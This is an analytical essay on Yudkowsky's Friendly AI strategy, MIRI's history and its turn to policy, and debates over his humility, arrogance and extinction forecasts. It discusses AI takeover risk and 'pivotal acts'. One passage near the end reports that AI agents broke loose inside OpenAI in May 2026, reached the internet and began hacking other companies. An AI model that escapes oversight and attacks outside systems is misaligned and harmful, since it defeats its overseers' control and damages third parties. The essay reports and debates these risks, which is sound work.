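Suppose, using invented numbers, that five teams are about to build a superintelligence. The most careful team has a 2 per cent chance of giving it good goals, and each of the others has a 1 per cent chance. Even the most careful team will almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky compared this to stepping on ground that might hide a landmine. Someone who doesn't know where the mines are can protect himself only by staying still until he knows the ground is safe.

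This shows that the best project is not necessarily safe enough, but not that it should stop. If the other four teams will go ahead anyway, a 2 per cent chance is twice as good as a 1 per cent chance.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded the AGI company DeepMind in 2010, made that case in the comments. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer to develop than the first powerful AGI. Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer permitted methods, so Legg thought it would probably finish too late to matter. Most AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about safety was nuts. If someone was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers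 had never considered the danger. He advised making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible.

Yudkowsky answered that Friendly AI is AGI with a large share of possible designs ruled out as unstable, so nobody could add it later as a module. He also said that people must stop thinking about rivals and deadlines to see what the problem requires, and that if they lack the time, "Too bad." This advice doesn't answer a question about strategy, though it may be good for a researcher.

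Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, gave a better answer, which Yudkowsky endorsed. Nesov accepted that if disaster were otherwise 99.9 per cent likely, people should use a plan they knew had a 1 per cent chance of working. But he denied that last-minute safety measures could provide even that. He compared them to finding ten more bits of a 150-bit key after finding the first hundred. The ten bits make a random guess about a thousand times more likely to succeed, but with forty still missing, the chance is roughly one in a trillion. Legg's partial measures are worthless if Friendliness is like a key, but each improvement helps if outcomes range from terrible to good, as another commenter believed. Neither side had evidence for its view.

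Yvain, a commenter, suggested as a compromise that Yudkowsky keep researching until the last moment when he could still beat his competitors. Yudkowsky replied that he was not very afraid of them, because there was "an upper bound on how smart you can be, and still be that stupid". He thought anyone smart enough to build AGI would probably see the danger and slow down, as he had. He admitted that he was generalizing from one data point, and called this hope the last thread on which humanity's fate hung. A reader later objected that intelligent people can be willing to gamble with other people's lives, and that institutions can push decent people into doing so. Legg is a counterexample to Yudkowsky's prediction, since he took the danger seriously in 2008 and started a company to build AGI two years later.

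### Code, proofs and who checks them

Other readers thought that a method that produces no code cannot fail and so cannot be tested. One compared Yudkowsky to a man who plans to write the Great American Novel by thinking quietly about it all his life. Someone answered that the plan sounds better if a bad novel could destroy the world. A third reader didn't expect code but wanted a formal definition of "Friendly" or, failing that, "a quantitative anything". This demand is fairer because people can examine a definition without running any code. Yudkowsky referred readers to "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", his proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. He had described that idea only in words, not in mathematics.

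Samantha, another reader, asked whether any human being could be completely certain that a design would not destroy humanity. Yudkowsky said he was not asking for certainty. He wanted three things:

- a precise statement of what Friendliness means at the root of the system;
- a proof, probably with a computer's help, that the initial system has this property if its transistors work as they should;
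- a theory of how the system reasons about changing itself, including what it must prove before each change.

Yudkowsky distinguished precision from formality, because people can label things they don't understand and write the labels in logical symbols. But his own list has the same weakness, since a flawless proof about the wrong definition of Friendliness would be worthless and its author might not notice. One commenter asked who would check Yudkowsky's work if he were at the top of his field, and how he would know that his experts weren't yes-men.

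In the comments on "The Level Above Mine", Hanson objected, "Your faith in math is misplaced." He said that mathematical ability is not closely tied to achievement outside mathematics, and that honing it takes time away from thinking about other things. Yudkowsky replied that he had no blind faith in mathematics and shared Hanson's dislike of using it to impress, but that he expected his next few problems to require more of it than he had used so far, at about the level Jaynes used.

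Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, returned to this years later in the same thread. He asked whether Yudkowsky still thought so, since the main open problems now looked philosophical to him. He said the difficulty was usually having no idea how to approach a question, and mathematics helps only once there is an approach. He pointed out that cryptographers had often adopted formal definitions of "security" that proved wrong years later, even though hundreds of people were trying to break each other's ideas. He could not see how defining Friendliness would be so much easier that one person could do it with confidence.

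Yudkowsky agreed that it was not a job for one person. Other team members would have to check the work, and he wanted at least one of them to be a first-rate cryptographer. He thought the hardest solutions to verify would be a test for which computations are not people and an account of how moral progress differs from moral error. Wei Dai replied that a team can't finish the philosophy and then hand it over for formalizing, because what mathematics can express affects which concepts are usable. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), Dai suggested judging a future Friendly AI team by the record of past attempts to solve philosophical problems. By that comparison, the team is very unlikely to get a whole range of such problems fully right.

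This is the most serious objection to the standard, because it applies even to someone who meets it. Jaynes could check his results against each other and against simple cases, but nobody has a comparable way to check a theory of moral progress.

### The standard at MIRI

MIRI spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with human extinction and clear thinking, according to its January 2024 strategy update. In 2013 it turned to what it calls Agent Foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should handle things like logical uncertainty and changes to itself. Its new bylaws still allowed it to build the AI "as necessary".

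Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records how Yudkowsky defended the plan that October. He said civilization was not dealing with Friendliness on its own, "so our mission: just go do it". He had little hope of giving safety results to a careless AGI project thirty years later, because such a project would need to have worked with that concern from the start.

By then he had made the standard more specific. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, asked whether a statistical vision system of the kind Google might build could go into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that, provided people understood the learning algorithm and the vision system made no decisions about policy. He wanted rigour mainly where a system changes itself, because an error there could permanently alter the system's purpose.

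Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, suspected that Yudkowsky wanted a theorem-prover when statistical testing might be enough. Yudkowsky said he would gladly accept a 99.999 per cent statistical guarantee but didn't believe testing could provide even 90 per cent. He argued that even if a system works ten thousand times in simulation, its first run in the real world takes place under different conditions, and that becoming superintelligent changes conditions no earlier test could vary. This is a stronger argument than his appeal to Nature in 2008, because he specified which kind of evidence would fail and why. Steinhardt was not convinced that safety had to be built in from the start. He thought that the more technical safety work people did, the later they could add safety. He also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

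Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, said in the same meeting that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning". MIRI hoped to have something better ready first. In 2017 it began a second, more practical programme, writing software to test ideas for a kind of AI whose inner workings people could understand. It kept most of the results confidential. The programme partly matched Legg's advice to work with something concrete. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the programme had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work.

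The failure does not settle whether the standard was right. Safety may require that much understanding and MIRI could not reach it, or MIRI may have been looking for the wrong kind. But Legg's prediction about timing has held up well. MIRI now thinks that alignment research, the current name for most of what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, is very unlikely to succeed in time.

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (December 2025), Wei Dai argued that MIRI's plan to build a world-altering Friendly AI had been a mistake even given what people knew at the time, because a small team would face safety problems it could not see. One commenter replied that whoever builds the machine will face the same problems, and that the actual outcome will probably be much worse than if the MIRI of 2010 had built it. Another thought Yudkowsky's talks and introductions could have sped up the race even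 if MIRI had never planned to build anything. Legg is said to have learned of AGI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and DeepMind's founders met the investor Peter Thiel through Yudkowsky.

### A rule for everyone

MIRI's 2024 update links to "The Magnitude of His Own Folly" and ranks policy and public communication above research. MIRI wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. In 2002 Yudkowsky had resolved not to proceed until he knew it was safe, and he now wanted an international agreement to hold everyone to that rule.

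According to a footnote to the update, he and Soares believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first make people smarter, for instance by running human minds on computers. Yudkowsky, who had worried in 2008 that he personally might lack the talent, now thought the same of everyone. He had already written in December 2002 that he would like to see research organizations pursue intelligence enhancement, if anyone would pay at least a hundred million dollars a year.

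Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, added a dissent to the update, saying that research remained the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term. A commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter noted that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein did without it, so a long failure by a few like-minded people is weak evidence that a problem is beyond human ability. In December 2024 MIRI nevertheless concluded that the field had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally called Agent Foundations "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency.

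Yudkowsky's own position has hardened. In late 2021 he wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone", and in March 2023 he called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, August 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. The next month he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "anyone" in the title includes careful builders, and his 2002 argument had likewise made no exception for himself.

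On 16 September 2026, the first anniversary of the book's publication, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) published a post also called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (So8res is Soares's username). They recounted how AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI that May, reached the internet and, by July, begun hacking other companies. They also gave away 1,000 copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

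## Humility as preparing to be surpassed

Near the end of the post, Yudkowsky gives himself credit for humility only when he makes a specific effort because an unwelcome possibility might be true. He writes that acting modest and admitting doubt are easy. He had known too many people who answered a counterargument with "I am but a fallible mortal" and then did exactly what they had planned. In his own case, he might have had too little talent, so he prepared for someone better.

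He had held a version of this view for two years. In "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" (2006) he defined humility as taking specific actions in anticipation of one's own errors, and said that people who confess their fallibility and do nothing about it are boasting of their modesty. "The Proper Use of Humility", from the same year, describes a student who rechecks the answers to a mathematics test in case the first check missed something, and another who doesn't check at all, saying that no amount of checking can bring certainty. In "Tsuyoku Naritai!" (Japanese for "I want to become stronger"), he told readers never to confess a flaw to him "unless you can tell me what you plan to do about it".

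In the earlier essays, the action makes the error less likely. The student who checks again will probably get a better mark. But Yudkowsky couldn't give himself more native talent, so in 2008 all he could do was limit the damage by helping somebody else succeed.

### The efforts he counted

Yudkowsky says he was writing partly for "some younger mind" who might overtake him. He wanted to mark his successes and mistakes so that this person would not lose the years he had lost. He also says he had given up his theories when they fell short of Jaynes's standard.

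These efforts are evidence of humility only if he would have been less likely to make them without it. In Bayesian terms,

new odds = old odds × P(effort if he takes the possibility seriously) ÷ P(effort if he doesn't).

Yudkowsky's blog is only weak evidence that he was preparing to be surpassed. He says he had many reasons for writing it, and a man certain of his own genius would also want donors, colleagues and readers. If, to use invented numbers, a man preparing to be surpassed would write the blog with probability 0.9 and a man certain of his genius with probability 0.8, it should move an undecided observer only from 50 to 53 per cent. Yudkowsky's warnings about his own mistakes are stronger evidence, because fewer confident people publish such warnings before they have succeeded at anything. If the probabilities for the warnings are 0.6 and 0.2, the observer moves from 50 to 75 per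 cent.

Giving up the theories was probably the hardest of the three for Yudkowsky, but it is the weakest evidence that he expected to fall short. He gave them up in late 2002 so that he could do the work properly himself, and he would have had the same reason even if he had been sure of his talent.

One commenter could not see why it should hurt Yudkowsky's ego that someone better existed. Yudkowsky replied that he did want someone smarter to take over, both for everyone's sake and because he was scared, wanted a vacation and felt a bit isolated, but that it would still be "a severe blow to my ego". He compared this to a race, where finishing feels good and winning a medal feels good in a different way. He did not intend to work on the feeling, so long as he put the appropriate effort into preparing for a successor "without betting the whole farm on it". This policy is sensible, but he never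 said how much effort was appropriate, so nobody else could tell whether he was doing enough.

### Forty, and the search for a successor

Yudkowsky wrote that at 40 he would "hit a brick wall" and could then only pass on his resources to someone still young enough to learn. When readers asked why 40, he said that his father had changed at that age. A commenter pointed out that Conway had passed 40 before Herreshoff was born, which means Conway was well past the supposed wall when the two met.

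Yudkowsky kept working after he turned 40 in September 2019, and MIRI's confidential research programme continued for another year. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of 43 points about why AGI is likely to kill everyone. Near the end he writes that he knew he lacked the physical stamina to be a star researcher, and had tried "really really hard" to replace himself before his health got worse. He complains that the world is leaving the job of pointing out lethal problems to "one tired guy with health problems".

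Yudkowsky was now describing a lack of stamina, whereas the forecast was about losing the ability to learn, so this doesn't show that the forecast came true. The problem was also much older. In 2012 Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky was still hampered by a cognitive exhaustion he had first described in 2000, when he was about 20. He had tried dozens of remedies, and worked productively each day until the exhaustion set in.

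The writing did attract people. One reader said in the 2008 thread that they would certainly not be the one to surpass Yudkowsky, but that he had raised them to a level where they might guide the person who would. Muehlhauser is the best-documented recruit. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he recalls assuming he wasn't special enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow, until Louie Helm of the institute called and talked him into it. Within nine months of that first contact, he went from intern to researcher to executive director. He told others to apply too and let the institute be the one to say no. But Muehlhauser was running the organization, and Yudkowsky needed someone who could take over the science.

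In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity "still has only one gamepiece" that could write such a list, meaning himself. He said that reading the list could not make anyone a core researcher, because what matters is the ability to write it without prompting. He did not know how to train that ability in others, which undercuts his 2008 plan. A commenter on "The Level Above Mine" had anticipated this problem, suggesting that good philosophical intuition might be the rarest ingredient in Friendly AI research because nobody knows how to teach it or test for it in the young.

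He didn't think money would solve the problem either. If funders paid $5 million each to geniuses from fields where good results are easy to recognize, the geniuses would probably not know what needed doing. The funders could not tell good work from bad unless he checked it for them, and he lacked the stamina to do that. He had somewhat more hope in promising to pay large rewards afterwards to anyone who did good work, though someone would still have to judge it.

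His main evidence that he had no peer was that nobody else had published such a list. He allowed that some people might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up. The comments suggest other reasons. One reader had avoided discussing a "pivotal act", in which the first people with a powerful AGI use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The reader was afraid of giving bad actors ideas, and assumed that people better at mathematics and philosophy were already considering it in private. Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 against the second kind of reasoning, which turns doubt about one's ability into a reason to do nothing.

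Other researchers kept quiet about pivotal acts because they did not think that survival would depend on one decisive act. They expected AI to become dangerous gradually, with smaller disasters as warnings. Someone who believed this could be far more capable than Yudkowsky and still never have written his list. Yudkowsky allowed for such people by saying that noticing and fixing flaws in the list takes the same ability as writing it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano soon published his own account of where he agreed and disagreed with him.

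The edition of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website, last updated in May 2025, keeps the verdict that the field of AI safety is not making real progress. It leaves out his remarks about his stamina and his attempts to replace himself, as well as his statement that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken.

### The charge of arrogance

In *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), the LessWrong user multifoliaterose objected to the advice in "Tsuyoku Naritai!" that people should take no pride in confessing their biases. Multifoliaterose argued that people do what makes them feel good, and that it hurts to learn something unflattering about oneself. Pride in self-doubt would offset some of that pain, making people less tempted to explain the evidence away. Multifoliaterose had learned this from painful experience, after believing in high school that God had planned for them to save the human race.

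People who are rewarded for confessing doubt have no reason to act on it. Yudkowsky avoids this problem in "The Level Above Mine" by taking credit only for what he has done about his doubt.

Multifoliaterose also suspected that Yudkowsky thought himself nearly the most important person in history, since he had not denied it when another user said so. After a reader pointed to "The Level Above Mine", multifoliaterose added an edit calling it reassuring and saying that it significantly weakened the suspicion, but still wanted an explicit denial. In the edit, multifoliaterose credited Yudkowsky's public self-doubt and did not mention the efforts, so the kind of admission that Yudkowsky called cheap had at least reassured this critic. In 2014 multifoliaterose added that the article had been needlessly negative and that its criticisms did not apply to MIRI at that time.

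Yudkowsky answered that success was not assured and that he did not believe he was the protagonist, "because the world is not a story". He also asked whether anybody was ever allowed to believe they were saving the world. He complained that critics had forbidden a conclusion on psychological grounds and then reasoned backwards from that to facts about AI.

Another commenter argued that to think someone's work on Friendly AI is hugely important, one has to believe that the world is in danger, that Friendly AI is possible and would help, and that this person's work contributes to it. Only the last belief is about the person. If the others are true, even a small contribution matters a great deal, so people can think their work vital without thinking highly of their own talent. The commenter did believe that Yudkowsky overrated his technical ability, though by less than the article suggested.

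The argument then turned to numbers. Multifoliaterose put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical role in a successful Friendly AI project below one in a billion (10⁻⁹). Someone else made a rough calculation that gave at least one in ten thousand, and pointed out what happens to a person who is 90 per cent sure of the lower figure:

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

The answer is about ten thousand times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the view the person thinks is probably wrong. To stay below one in a billion, multifoliaterose would have to give the rival calculation less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, which is very confident for someone arguing for self-doubt.

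One reader worried less about Yudkowsky's confidence than about insularity, because outside experts were not testing the institute's ideas. Others replied that the institute's researchers had published academic papers and that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was a partner in LessWrong. Outside review fits Yudkowsky's own idea of humility, since people who expect to make mistakes should want others to look for them.

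Two years later, *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* (Muehlhauser, 2012) asked readers for the worst examples of the institute's arrogance. One reader quoted the passage in "Competent Elites" about ordinary AI researchers, whose conference Yudkowsky had left early. Yudkowsky challenged his critics to "find someplace I call myself a mathematical genius, anywhere". A commenter asked around and found nobody who could recall an instance. Someone from the institute said that he was very good at mathematics but no Terence Tao, and that they had at various times considered hiring him an advanced tutor. Hiring the tutor, rather than just considering it, would have passed his 2008 test.

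Many readers wanted results. One said that accurate boasts would bother few people, but that the institute had been announcing advances for years without publishing them. Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that people who are instinctively alarmed when anyone aims above their social status had made up much of the "arrogance". He later wrote that one should discuss an idea on its merits before discussing the psychology of those who hold it. His 2012 reply did not do this, and it did not answer the readers who wanted to see papers.

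Muehlhauser responded better that year to a harsher critic, Karnofsky, who was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. After reading a draft of Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser said that its complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong but never clearly answered in writing, and that he was working on both. Karnofsky counted this significantly in the institute's favour because it made him think the problems were more likely to get fixed.

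### Whether to trust his estimates

Later critics were more concerned with Yudkowsky's influence, particularly on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Carla Zoe Cremer's "Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists" (2020) links to "The Level Above Mine", but it is about the danger of a movement whose members think too much alike.

Ben Garfinkel's "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates" (2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger no more weight than those of other smart people who had spent a reasonable amount of time on the subject. Garfinkel's evidence was that a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone soon. Garfinkel decided to publish after "Death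 with Dignity", a post in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's survival as almost hopeless. The post had a large effect on readers without offering substantial new arguments, which suggested to Garfinkel that they were responding to Yudkowsky's authority.

Garfinkel soon came to think that his article's main claim lacked support, because he had not properly weighed his examples against Yudkowsky's long experience and role in inventing the arguments. He had also called the examples cherry-picked without explaining that they were the first that came to mind. He still believed that the record showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. Some readers had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay. He replied that few teenagers found an organization and spend years acting on an essay. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously is not always its best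 judge, since overconfidence can lead someone to accept an idea early.

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, downvoted the article. He thought that most people with cleaner records had never made big claims, and that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but said he was valuable to others mainly because he showed them which ideas to take seriously, and that his exact probabilities matter little for that.

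Another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that these probabilities matter a lot to anyone deciding what to fund. Preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity is useful only if AI doesn't wipe out humanity anyway. If the chance of AI killing everyone is 99.99 per cent, a figure Shah had only heard second-hand was Yudkowsky's, that work matters in one case out of 10,000. If the chance is 50 per cent, it matters in half of them, which makes it 5,000 times as valuable. Ngo answered that people should divide their resources among several views of the world rather than adopt anyone's numbers wholesale. Shah pointed out that they would still have to decide how much to allocate to Yudkowsky's view.

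Yudkowsky's test of humility applies to forecasts as well as to talent. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that some of his analysis was guaranteed to be mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". But a probability close to 1 has almost no room to rise. Suppose a forecaster's analysis gives a 99 per cent chance of extinction. The forecaster then admits a 5 per cent chance that the analysis is badly wrong, in which case the odds are even. The estimate becomes

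0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.9655.

Extinction is still very likely, but the chance of survival has risen from 1 per cent to about 3.5 per cent. For a donor making Shah's choice, work on pandemics is now more than three times as valuable.
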